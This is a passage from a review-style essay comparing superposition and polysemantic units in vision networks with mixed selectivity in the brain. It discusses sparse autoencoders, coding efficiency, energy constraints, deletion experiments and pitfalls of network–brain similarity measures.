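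However, such a nonlinearity doesn't seem to be necessary. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain scans from the activations of several image networks. They kept only the units that contributed most to the prediction and checked whether these predicted the scans better than the same number of randomly rotated axes. The units predicted better in many of the networks, including some vision transformers whose layers have no nonlinearity at their output. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained with captions or without any labels had more specialised units than those trained to classify photographs. The units' axes may matter even without a nonlinearity because common training methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, which treats these axes differently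 from other directions.

### Looking for a dictionary of features

Dictionary learning is a more direct way to find features in superposition. It describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few elements from a long list. The sparse autoencoders in the section on InceptionV1 are one version of it. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 and 1997 that dictionary learning on natural images produces elements that resemble the preferred patterns of simple cells in V1.

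In sparse coding theory, V1 neurons are the dictionary elements, so features that overlap in an image's pixels each get their own neuron. If the cortex used superposition, features would instead overlap in the neurons, and a later stage would separate them. The success of sparse coding in explaining V1 is therefore not evidence that V1 neurons share features, and if anything it suggests that they don't.

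*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to interpret POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses them to relate a deep network to the brain. The features that sparse autoencoders find in POYO+ describe the transformer's activations, which can combine signals from many neurons, so they can't show whether the neurons themselves represent more features than there are neurons.

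Training a sparse autoencoder on the recordings would be difficult because there is so little data. Gorton trained hers on five billion samples from InceptionV1, whereas Vinken and colleagues recorded responses to 1,379 images at 449 sites. An autoencoder with twice as many directions as sites would have about one and a half images per direction, so it could fit many directions to noise or to individual images.

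The number of neurons may be less of an obstacle. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, cite a mathematical result that allows exact recovery of the features if only a few are present at a time and the neurons' responses roughly preserve the distances between such inputs. If each neuron weights the features at random, the number of neurons required is proportional to

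k ln(n/k)

where k is the number of features present and n the number possible. For 20 features out of 10,000, the formula gives 124, before a constant factor. A few hundred noiseless neurons could therefore be enough. Real neurons are noisy, so the experiment would need more neurons or many repetitions of each image.

### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would need a list of features that didn't come from clustering the recordings. An experimenter could make images in which many properties vary independently, and show each property alone and in combination with others. Independence matters because the experimenter could otherwise divide one property, such as the orientation of a curve, into many values and count each value as a separate feature.

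The next step would be to read all the features from the same neurons with a single decoder and test it on new images. Superposition predicts that the decoder can read more features than there are dimensions, and that it will make particular errors. If the directions for cats and cars overlap, a car should distort the reading of a cat by an amount that can be calculated from the responses to each alone. Features at right angles should not cause this error. Noise and competition between objects can also cause errors, so the pattern of errors is better evidence of superposition than their number.

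The number of dimensions in visual cortex activity is hard to measure. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, measured how the variance in brain scans is spread over different directions in activation space. The variance fell steadily over nearly four orders of magnitude, without reaching a point where the remaining directions carried only noise. They argue that estimates of dimensionality therefore reflect the number of images and recording channels in an experiment more than any property of the cortex. The number of dimensions cannot exceed the number of neurons, which they put at four to six billion for human visual cortex. If visual cortex represented a million features, it would have at least 4,000 neurons for each.

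In some cases the features may be fewer than the neurons. Chang and Tsao's axis code describes faces with 50 numbers, far fewer than the cells in a face patch, so each cell can mix many of those numbers without superposition. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues leave open a similar possibility for V4, that the neurons' varied preferences are combinations of a small set of shared elements. But Chang and Tsao chose the 50 numbers to describe faces, and the cells could also represent features that those numbers leave out.

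Finally, the test would have to allow for the neurons that the experimenter didn't record. Suppose that an area has N neurons, of which we record m at random. If the area's features have directions at right angles, but not lined up with single neurons, their typical overlap within the recording is

√(1/m − 1/N)

If the area instead uses superposition with randomly chosen directions, the typical overlap is √(1/m), where m is the number of recorded neurons. For 1,000 recorded neurons out of a million, the overlap is 0.0316 with or without superposition, so no realistic experiment could distinguish the two cases. If we recorded half of the neurons, the overlap would be about 30% smaller without superposition than with it. A test is therefore more likely to be decisive in a small brain, or in a small and well-defined group of cells, than in an area of monkey or human cortex.

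## Do the two kinds of mixing solve the same problem?

Within a single task, the two kinds of mixing probably solve opposite problems. Nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex spreads a few variables over many dimensions, so that a simple readout can respond to combinations of them. Superposition fits many features into few dimensions while still letting a readout recover each one. An animal that has learned many tasks may need both kinds of mixing.

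### The case for treating them as one

Some researchers use "polysemanticity" and "mixed selectivity" almost interchangeably. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) says in a footnote that neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Lecomte and colleagues subtitled their paper on incidental polysemanticity *An Alternative Origin Story of Mixed Selectivity from Incidental Causes*, although their experiments used only artificial networks.

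Both terms describe an element whose response is ambiguous on its own, and in both cases a later stage can resolve the ambiguity by combining several elements. Black and colleagues imagine one unit that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If a unit in the next layer is active only when both of these are, it can detect cars without responding to clocks or dumbbells. A neuron that receives input from mixed prefrontal neurons could work the same way.

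Liu and colleagues cite mixed selectivity, in both brains and artificial networks, as a reason to assume that neural systems use superposition. This is weak evidence, since rotating the features alone would also produce mixed neurons. They also note that neurons, from V1 cells to face cells, are tuned to similar features in different individuals and even different species. This points the other way, because it suggests that some prominent features reliably get their own neurons.

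### Expanding and compressing

Shi and colleagues distinguish the two ideas by their proposed benefits, which are higher dimensionality for mixed selectivity and a larger number of recoverable features for superposition. The table lists the resulting differences.

| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What is mixed | a few task variables, such as an object and a rule | many features of the input, such as cat faces and car fronts |
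| How often each is present | every variable has a value on every trial | each feature is absent from most inputs |
| Effect on dimensions | more than separate neurons would give (24 instead of 8 in the sequence-memory experiment) | fewer dimensions than features (2 for 5 features in the toy model) |
| Where the nonlinearity is needed | in the mixed neurons, to create new dimensions | in the readout, to remove interference |
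| What the readout recovers | combinations, such as exclusive-or | each feature separately |

The clearest difference is nonlinearity. In the toy model of superposition, the hidden activations are weighted sums of the features, so recordings from that layer would show only linear mixed selectivity, which doesn't help solve the exclusive-or problem.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise the conditions for superposition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The sequence-memory task doesn't meet the second condition, because its ten possible values (four first objects, four second objects and two tasks) are far fewer than the neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded.

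There was no shortage of dimensions even if we count each combination of two objects and a task as a feature. That gives 24 features, each occurring on only about 4% of trials, so they are sparse, as superposition requires. But the activity reached 24 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own.

The two ideas are more similar when we consider everything an animal has learned. A monkey performs one task at a time, so the variables of different tasks seldom matter together, just as cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph. Fusi and colleagues argue from scarcity that tasks must share prefrontal neurons, and the argument for superposition also relies on scarcity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention that engineers have trained a single artificial network on several unrelated tasks to make better use of a fixed architecture. The prefrontal cortex might similarly expand the variables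 of the current task while using overlapping directions for different tasks, but recordings from one task can't show whether it does.

### When mixing makes stimuli harder to recover

Mixing can also do harm. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, analysed neurons that respond to two stimuli at once, such as two objects in a scene. Each neuron's average response was a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. One group gave more weight to the first stimulus and the other to the second. Orhan and Ma then calculated how accurately an ideal readout could estimate each stimulus from the noisy responses.

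They explain the result with a simplified model of two neurons:

r₁ = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w)·s₁ + w·s₂ + noise

If w is 1, each neuron responds to one stimulus. As w approaches 0.5, the neurons become more alike. Subtracting one response from the other gives

r₁ − r₂ = (2w − 1)(s₁ − s₂) + noise

To find the difference between the stimuli, a readout has to divide the difference between the two neurons' responses by 2w − 1, which also magnifies the noise. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, mixing multiplies the variance of the estimate of either stimulus by ½(1 + 1/(2w − 1)²). This factor is 1.9 for w = 0.8 and 13 for w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, both neurons respond only to the average of the stimuli, so no readout can separate them.

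In the full model, mixing increased the variance by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of stimuli, and the increase was largest for similar stimuli. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 was always more harmful than halving the neurons' responses or doubling their noise variance relative to the mean. Noise shared by the two groups could reduce the harm, as could differences in the weights of individual neurons.

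The harm depends on how similarly the population's activity changes when either stimulus changes, not on whether the mixing is linear. Orhan and Ma also tried a nonlinear rule that physiologists had fitted to neurons in a motion-sensitive area, and it could be just as damaging. If weights can be negative, one neuron can respond to s₁ + s₂ and the other to s₁ − s₂. The activity changes caused by the two stimuli are then at right angles, so with independent noise and suitably scaled weights, the pair is as accurate as two specialised neurons. Orhan and Ma excluded negative weights from their main model because they wanted it to match physiological data.

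The toy model of superposition assumes instead that features are usually absent, that their directions can have negative components, and that activations contain no noise. As Shi and colleagues point out, a readout with a negative bias and a ReLU is also not among the unbiased and linear estimators that Orhan and Ma studied. In Orhan and Ma's model, both stimuli are always present, so a readout can't benefit from either being rare.

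The two analyses are compatible. The readout for six features in four units also fails when two features are present together. Whether shared neurons are a problem depends largely on how often the things they represent occur together.

It also depends on what the brain needs to know. If an animal only needs the average of two stimuli, neurons that average them are ideal. Orhan and Ma suggest that linear mixing may be a by-product of other computations, such as recognising an object regardless of its position, but they don't test this.

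### Protection against noise

Nonlinear mixing can make a code more reliable even if the task never requires combining features. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes for stimuli with K features, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. Neurons in a code of order 1 are purely selective, while each neuron in a code of order K responds to one complete stimulus.

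Noise causes an error when it makes the response to one stimulus look like the response to another. The codes should therefore keep responses far apart without using too much energy, which Johnston and colleagues measure as the sum of the squared firing rates. The squared distance between the two most similar responses, divided by the energy, is

2O / K

The table shows the results of their formulas for three features with five values each. The error rates are approximate and assume that every code has the same total energy and noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.

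| Each neuron responds to | Neurons needed | Squared distance ÷ energy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| a combination of two | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 800,000 |
| a combination of three | 125 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

A population of neurons that each respond to many stimuli could be as reliable as a population of more selective neurons, because rotating the activity preserves the distances between the responses to different stimuli.

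When energy is limited, codes with less mixing can have a smaller average error. In the last code, all stimuli are equally far apart, so an error is as likely to produce a completely different stimulus as a similar one. This is a disadvantage for a property like orientation, where a small error does little harm. Johnston and colleagues predict that neurons combine fewer features where the brain needs to make finer distinctions, but so far the support for this is indirect.

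The mixed codes resist noise because they use more neurons. The example has only 15 feature values, but the mixed codes need 75 or 125 neurons. Superposition uses fewer neurons than features, which tends to make a code less robust. In the code for six features in four units, the squared distance divided by the energy is 1, half of what six separate units would give. Protection against noise is therefore a plausible reason for nonlinear mixing in the brain, but it doesn't explain superposition well.

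### Why neurons might specialise

If mixing has these benefits, it is less obvious why some neurons respond to just one variable. One possible reason is that firing rates can't be negative and spikes use energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under certain conditions, a population uses the least energy when each neuron depends on at most one factor.

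For example, let two independent factors e₁ and e₂ vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that responds only to e₁ needs a baseline firing rate of 1 to keep its rate from falling below 0. A neuron that responds to 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ would reach −1.4 when e₁ is −1 and e₂ is 1, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. A second mixed neuron that responds to 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ also needs a baseline of 1.4. The two mixed neurons carry the same information as two specialised ones, but the energy of their baselines is 3.92 (2 × 1.4²) instead of 2.

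The proof assumes that the factors are independent, that the neurons respond to them linearly and that the total variance of the responses is fixed. Without the last condition, the neurons could save energy by not responding at all. Another theorem covers neurons that receive mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them. The published statement of this theorem left out assumptions it needs, including linear responses and a fixed total size of the readout weights. The current version of the paper corrects it.

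Whittington and colleagues also trained artificial networks on six independent factors. The units specialised only if the activations couldn't be negative and training penalised both high activity and large weights; otherwise they were mixed. In deeper networks that had to undo a nonlinear distortion of the input, units stayed mixed in early layers and specialised only in later ones. The same constraints can therefore have different results in different layers, depending on what each layer still has to compute.

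Variables need not be fully independent for neurons to specialise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that specialisation depends mainly on whether the variables can take their extreme values together. Suppose a neuron responds to s₁ + s₂, two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, which uses an energy of 4. Two specialised neurons need a baseline of 1 each, which uses a total energy of 2. But if the lowest values never occur together and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1 and uses less energy than the two specialised neurons.

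This could explain two conflicting experiments on rodents' entorhinal cortex, where grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, grid cells still encoded only position after the experimenters introduced rewards. In the other, their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards, so the cells encoded both. Some reward locations were more likely than others in both experiments, so position and reward were never independent. But in the first experiment every combination of position and reward was possible, while in the second the rewards stayed in the same places all day. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a similar task, the units became mixed only if the rewards were fixed in every environment.

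Prefrontal experiments usually include nearly every combination of the variables, so this theory predicts specialised neurons. But physiologists find many mixed neurons there, so mixing must have a benefit that outweighs the extra energy it uses. Mixing may be needed to read combinations of the variables, and it may also protect against noise.

Polysemantic units seem to be an even clearer exception, since cats and cars are very often both absent. But separating sparse features saves very little energy. A unit that responds with a strength of 1 to either cats or cars uses an energy of 1 when one is present and 4 when both are. Two separate units would use 1 and 2 in total, so sharing uses more energy only when both are present. If cats and cars each appear in 1% of images, independently of each other, sharing increases the average energy by 1%. If each appeared in half of the images, the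 increase would be 50%.

For features that rarely occur together, a shortage of units could easily matter more than the extra energy that mixing uses. The theories don't predict when this would happen, because they assume more neurons than variables. Ordinary image classifiers may also be under less pressure than brains to keep activity low, since training usually penalises large weights but not high activity.

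Mixing may also pass from one layer to the next. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended the theory to variables whose patterns already overlap in the input. Penalising large weights then favours neurons that preserve this overlap, which can make them mix variables they would otherwise separate. It can also have the opposite effect, so polysemantic units in one layer don't guarantee more of them in the next.

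### Could random wiring produce both?

Random connections are a simpler possible cause and could produce either kind of mixing. Suppose each neuron adds up its inputs with random positive and negative weights and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. If ten inputs feed a thousand such neurons, the neurons respond to many different combinations, and their activity can occupy far more than ten dimensions, which is the kind of mixing that helps with exclusive-or. But if ten thousand rarely active inputs feed a thousand neurons, the inputs have to share neurons, and a suitable readout may still recover the few that are active.

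Random mixing can also work well. Orhan and Ma found that large populations with random mixing came close to the best possible accuracy, as long as the weights could be negative. Johnston and colleagues cite studies, particularly of smell, in which neurons that respond to random combinations let a population represent more stimuli reliably.

But random wiring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The axes that Khosla and colleagues found in sensory cortex recur across individuals, and the random-looking mixtures that Wójcik and colleagues recorded in prefrontal cortex became more orderly with training. Development and learning may therefore modify connections that start out random.

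### A test that would tell them apart

An experimenter could look for both kinds of mixing in the same layer or brain area by showing two features separately, together and not at all. For each unit or neuron, the interaction term is

I = r(both) − r(first) − r(second) + r(neither)

where r is the average response. It is zero if the effects of the two features add. Repeating this for many pairs also gives the dimensionality of the activity and the number of features that a single decoder can recover from new images. The table shows what we would expect in three idealised cases, measuring activity relative to the response when no feature is present.

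| What the layer does | Interaction terms | Dimensions | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives features directions at right angles | zero | as many as features | as many as dimensions |
| stores features in superposition | zero, if the mixing is linear | fewer than features | more than dimensions, if few are present |
| mixes features nonlinearly | large and varied | more than features | the features and many of their combinations |

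An interaction term does not by itself show that the network uses the combination of two features, because a unit's threshold can produce one anyway. Suppose a cat and a car each add 2 to the input of a unit with a bias of −1. After the ReLU, the unit's activation is 0 when neither is present, 1 when either is present alone, and 3 when both are present, so the interaction term is 1.

Recordings from IT have a similar problem. According to studies that Orhan and Ma cite, many neurons there respond to a pair of objects with the average of their responses to each alone. Such a neuron, if it responds with 1 to a cat, a car or both, and with 0 to neither, has an interaction term of −1. But if the whole population averages in this way, its activity for the pair is halfway between its activity for the cat and for the car, so the pair adds no new dimension and a linear readout can't solve exclusive-or.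 Measuring dimensionality as well as the interaction term would prevent the experimenter from mistaking averaging for a code for combinations.

Activity can expand into extra dimensions only if the experimenter tests fewer features than there are units, whereas superposition requires more features than units. The experiment therefore needs two parts, one for each case.

In InceptionV1, the layer that contains the cat-and-car unit passes 832 channels to the next layer, according to Black and colleagues. Forty features form 780 pairs, so the activity would occupy 820 dimensions if every feature and every pair had its own, and at most 40 if the effects only added. This part of the experiment would be feasible in a monkey because it needs only 821 types of image, which take about three and a half minutes to show once at four per second. The other part would need more than 832 independently varying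 features. A network can easily process the images, but a brain experiment would also require recording most of the relevant neurons.

Unmeasured variables could still mislead the experimenter. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects, and each of its units came to represent the position of just one. When they left one object out of their analysis, the units that represented it appeared to mix the positions of the other two, because the objects' positions were correlated. The backgrounds, sizes and positions in the images of cats and cars should therefore vary independently of which objects are shown.

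In an artificial network, the experimenter could also test whether later layers use the interactions. One way is to replace a layer's response to both features with the response that addition predicts, then check whether the network's output changes. Another is to train networks of the same width while varying how often the features occur together and whether the correct answer depends on their combination. Superposition should decrease as the features become more common, and nonlinear mixing should increase when the answer depends on combinations.

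Researchers have carried out parts of this test in different systems. Rigotti and colleagues measured nonlinear mixing and dimensionality in prefrontal cortex, but with far fewer variables than neurons. Bereska and colleagues estimated how many features artificial networks represent, but did not present each feature alone and in pairs. Liu and colleagues experimented only on artificial image encoders. They consider it an open question whether sparse features in superposition describe real neural activity well, and whether sparse autoencoders trained on recordings would be good enough to find them.

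## What does the comparison imply for interpreting vision networks?

In current vision models, weighted combinations of units are often easier to understand than single units. This partly supports the conclusion many researchers have drawn from polysemantic units, that they should look for features in combinations rather than in single units. But a common way of measuring the difference probably exaggerates it, and a combination that people understand isn't necessarily one that the network uses.

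### Are directions easier to understand than units?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared the units in several layers of a large CLIP transformer with directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. They rescaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, then calculated its monosemanticity score as the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of the unit's activations on the two images. They used a second network, DINOv2, to measure how similar the images were.

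In the last layer, the units averaged a score of 0.01, while the directions averaged 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the type and size of the autoencoder. Measuring similarity with a smaller CLIP network instead gave averages of 0.48 for the units and 0.54 to 0.62 for the directions. The score also matched people's judgments reasonably well. When participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units or directions, they chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on one thing in about 79% of cases.

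Autoencoders with only as many directions as the layer has units averaged 0.12 and 0.16. In one of them, about 90% of the directions scored higher than the units did. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on finding more features than units, so the gain is weak evidence for superposition.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. The best and worst of the 768 units in the last layer both scored about 0.01, which is more likely to be a result of the rescaling than a sign that every unit is equally incoherent. Activations in these layers can be positive or negative, so rescaling puts a unit's ordinary value near the middle of the scale, and almost every image counts towards its score.

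Suppose a unit's rescaled activation is 1 for ten photographs of koalas and 0.5 for 990 unrelated photographs. If any two koala photographs have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the unit's score is less than 0.001. If its activation for the unrelated photographs were 0, the score would be 1, although the ten strongest images would be the same. The directions of a sparse autoencoder are inactive for most images, so their scores aren't lowered in this way.

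Interpretable directions also miss some of the network's activity. An autoencoder that could use about 20 directions per image accounted for 67% of the variance in the last layer's activations. Allowing only one direction per image made the directions more monosemantic overall, but they accounted for only 31% of the variance.

Pach and colleagues also changed the activations of individual directions inside LLaVA, a model that passes CLIP's output for an image to a language model. They showed it a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they increased the activation of a direction that responds to pencils, the poem gradually turned into one about pencils. When they set the activation of a direction for knives to a negative value, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph of a cutting board but still described the board and the strawberries.

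To measure the effect more systematically, they asked LLaVA to name what it saw in one word, and compared that word with the images that most strongly activate the direction they had changed. Changing the direction raised the average similarity from 0.21 to 0.26. Photographs scored 0.28 with their correct labels and about 0.19 with random labels. Later parts of the model therefore respond to these directions in a way that fits the images that activate them. However, the test compared changing a direction with leaving the model alone, not with changing a single unit or a random direction, so it doesn't show that the learned directions give better control.

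*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses the directions as a source of hypotheses. Someone selects part of an image, and the autoencoder finds other images that activate the same directions. What those images have in common suggests what the network detected, and an experiment can then test that hypothesis. Single units can suggest hypotheses in the same way. The work on special axes gives a reason not to ignore them, since units match between networks better than randomly chosen directions do.

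### Are they the network's own features?

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activations well without finding the features behind them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions, on artificial activations. They made the activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time.

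When some features were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. This is a serious weakness for studying superposition, which is supposed to affect rare features most.

The test was hard because the activations had only 100 dimensions. By the formula k ln(n/k) from the section on visual cortex, reading 20 features out of 3,200 takes about 101, before a constant factor. Yet when all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them, while another found only three features. The second autoencoder's failure in that case was therefore due to its method, since the directions could be found.

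The survey by Shi and colleagues mentioned a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders with nearly random directions can get high scores. Korznikov and colleagues fixed or restricted parts of autoencoders trained on language models. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a description in words predicted a direction's activity, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of precise changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

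For the descriptions, the closest match came from autoencoders whose directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. This limit still leaves plenty of room to learn, because at 37 degrees, 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training, and the space has thousands of dimensions. The result is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the directions were meaningless.

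*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language models instead of the autoencoders. In many cases, particularly with larger models, directions from a random model were about as easy to describe as directions from a trained one. When the experimenters replaced the model's input with noise, the score for the descriptions fell close to chance. Apparently, a random network can preserve enough of the structure in its input for an autoencoder to find recognisable patterns.

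The features themselves differed, though. In a trained model, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words than those in earlier layers, whereas in a random model they remained tied to one or a few words at every depth. It would therefore help to measure how complex a feature is as well as how easily someone can describe it.

In the untrained image network that Klindt and colleagues tested, clusters of similar activations were more interpretable than individual units. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Only two of the measures they tried, both of their own design, reliably distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders.

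One of these measures compares the images that activate a direction with the images people have labelled as having some property, such as a striped belly on a bird. Since an autoencoder may divide a property among several directions, a program looks for a small group of directions that together cover the labelled images. Suppose 100 images show the property, and two directions each respond to a different 40 of them and to nothing else. The matching score, which combines accuracy and coverage, is 0.57 for either direction alone and 0.89 for the pair.

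The other measure uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. It tests whether the matched directions become active when the stripes are added and inactive when they are removed. This guards against directions that match the labels only because of a correlation, such as striped birds tending to live among reeds.

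Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Pach and colleagues' largest autoencoders contained directions with a perfect monosemanticity score of 1.00, but had lower average scores than some smaller ones. A direction that responded to just two nearly identical photographs would get a perfect score without representing anything useful.

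Sparse autoencoders can also split or merge features in predictable ways. Suppose "dog" and "curly coat" are separate features with perpendicular directions, and a poodle activates both with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with those two directions represents a poodle with a total activation of 2. If it replaces "curly coat" with a "poodle" direction halfway between the two, the total falls to 1.41. The penalty on activation favours this second solution, which leaves the "dog" direction inactive for poodles. Klotz and colleagues call this gap feature absorption, and list it with two related problems, splitting one feature into several directions and merging features that often occur together.

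Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different sets of directions, according to studies cited by Liu and colleagues. If one run learns a direction for "dog" and another learns directions for several breeds, both descriptions might be correct at different levels of detail. If the runs disagree in other ways, at least one has probably learned something that isn't a feature of the network.

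Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by the evidence they require. Showing that a decoder can read the feature from a layer supports only a weak claim. To show that the feature explains what the network does, researchers must change the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. The LLaVA experiment is therefore better evidence than a high monosemanticity score. Agreement with human labels is useful too, but a network may have features that people have no name for.

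### Does a unit matter less if nobody can label it?

Deletion experiments suggest that it doesn't. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues set the activations of units to zero and measured how much worse the network became at classifying images. They compared this with the class selectivity of each unit:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (μₘₐₓ + μₒₜₕₑᵣ)

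Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μₒₜₕₑᵣ is its average for all the other classes. Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance, since deleting a highly selective unit did not generally do more harm than deleting an unselective one.

The index measures how few classes activate a unit, not whether those classes are related. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, six of them animals, a unit that responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else has a selectivity of 0.8. One that responds equally to all six animals has a selectivity of only 0.29, although "animal" is easier to describe as a single feature than "cat or car". The experiment therefore didn't directly compare polysemantic units with monosemantic ones, though it does undermine the idea that selective units matter most.

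Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's role. In the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that deleting one unit often made little difference to overall accuracy but considerably reduced accuracy for particular classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, if deleting a unit lowered accuracy for one class by 50 percentage points and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points.

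Leavitt and Morcos later changed class selectivity during training instead of deleting units afterwards. Networks with less selective units performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better, whereas making the units more selective reduced accuracy. This is stronger evidence than deletion that image networks don't depend on class-selective units, since deleting a unit may do little harm only because other units carry the same information.

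Deleting a polysemantic unit can affect several features at once. In the example of six features in four units, deleting unit 1 makes the readout miss all three features that use it, whereas deleting a unit from a code with one unit per feature removes only one feature. But the remaining three units still respond differently to each of the six features, so a new readout could recover each feature when it occurs alone. Deletion therefore shows how much the existing network relies on a unit, but not whether other units carry the same information.

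Similarly, keeping only the neurons with an obvious preference would have discarded useful information in the sequence-memory experiment. After Rigotti and colleagues removed every neuron's average preference for one of the tasks, a decoder could still identify the task from the population's activity.

### Do similarity scores mislead?

Researchers often compare a network with a brain area by showing both the same images and using linear regression to predict one set of responses from the other. Accurate predictions suggest that the two systems represent similar things. Liu and colleagues show that superposition can lower prediction accuracy even if the systems have exactly the same features, because accuracy also depends on how each system combines them.

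For example, suppose four rare features vary independently and by the same amount. One network stores them in two units with activations f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄, and another uses f₁ − f₃ and f₂ − f₄. In either network, a readout with a ReLU can recover each feature when it occurs alone. But a linear regression from one network's activations to the other's explains only half of the variance. The table compares this pair with two networks that give each feature its own unit but share only three of their four features.

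| How the networks store features | Features in common | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| two units for four features, combined differently | 4 of 4 | 50% |
| one unit per feature | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The pair with fewer features in common gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations where two systems shared at least 70% of their features. They also studied representational similarity analysis, which calculates how similar a system's responses are to every pair of images, then correlates these similarities between the two systems. If both systems store the same n features along independent random directions in m units, the expected correlation is roughly

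m / (m + n)

For 100 units and 1,000 features, this is about 0.09. Yet if only ten features are present at a time, the recovery formula gives 46 units, before a constant factor, so 100 units could be enough to recover every feature. A very low score therefore doesn't show that two systems represent different features. Liu and colleagues don't consider the methods flawed, because the methods correctly measure how similar the activations are. The mistake is to treat this as a measure of how similar the features are.

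It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of layers from CLIP and DINO networks, training one sparse autoencoder on each pair. In most cases, the autoencoder's sparse activations from one layer predicted the other layer better than the first layer's units did. The researchers consider this consistent with superposition. However, the training rewarded the autoencoder for reconstructing each layer from the other's activations, so it could have learned to make better predictions even if neither layer stored features in superposition.

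*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network. It compared networks that had the same architecture but started from different random weights. In toy models with 64 features, networks with 16 or 32 units arranged the same features differently, and matching the directions the autoencoders learned instead of the units raised the score considerably. With only eight units the score fell, perhaps because the two networks represented few of the same features.

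The results for networks trained on photographs were mixed. In a vision transformer, matching directions worked better than matching units in both tested layers. In ResNet50, it worked better in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer may contain simpler features that need less separation, in which case the autoencoder's errors would outweigh the benefit of separating them.

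Longon and colleagues then predicted human brain scans from the two networks. In one person, using the autoencoder's learned directions instead of the units improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the results for three other people were similar. This could mean that superposition was hiding features that the networks share with the brain. But the autoencoder also adds a nonlinear step before the linear regression, which can improve predictions for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoder may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

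We also can't learn much about the brain's own code from the improvement, since the researchers changed only the network side of the comparison. They say there was too little scanning data to train reliable autoencoders on the brain, and they are unsure whether brains use superposition at all. Liu and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that arrange their features differently. Superposition would lower the scores less if the arrangements were similar, as they might be given the recurring axes in sensory cortex.

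A low similarity score between a network and a brain area can have several causes, including different features, different arrangements of the same features, noise, and too few recorded neurons. Applying an autoencoder to the network could help with differences in arrangement, but only if the directions it finds are close to the network's real features.

### Does mixing in the brain justify mixing in networks?

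The best evidence that mixed-selective neurons are useful concerns nonlinear mixing of variables that a task requires the animal to combine, such as a picture and a rule. Sorting photographs into categories doesn't obviously require a network to combine cats with cars, so polysemantic units need not be useful just because evolution has kept mixed-selective neurons. A unit that responds to either cats or cars may save space, or it may be an accident of training that does too little harm for training to correct.

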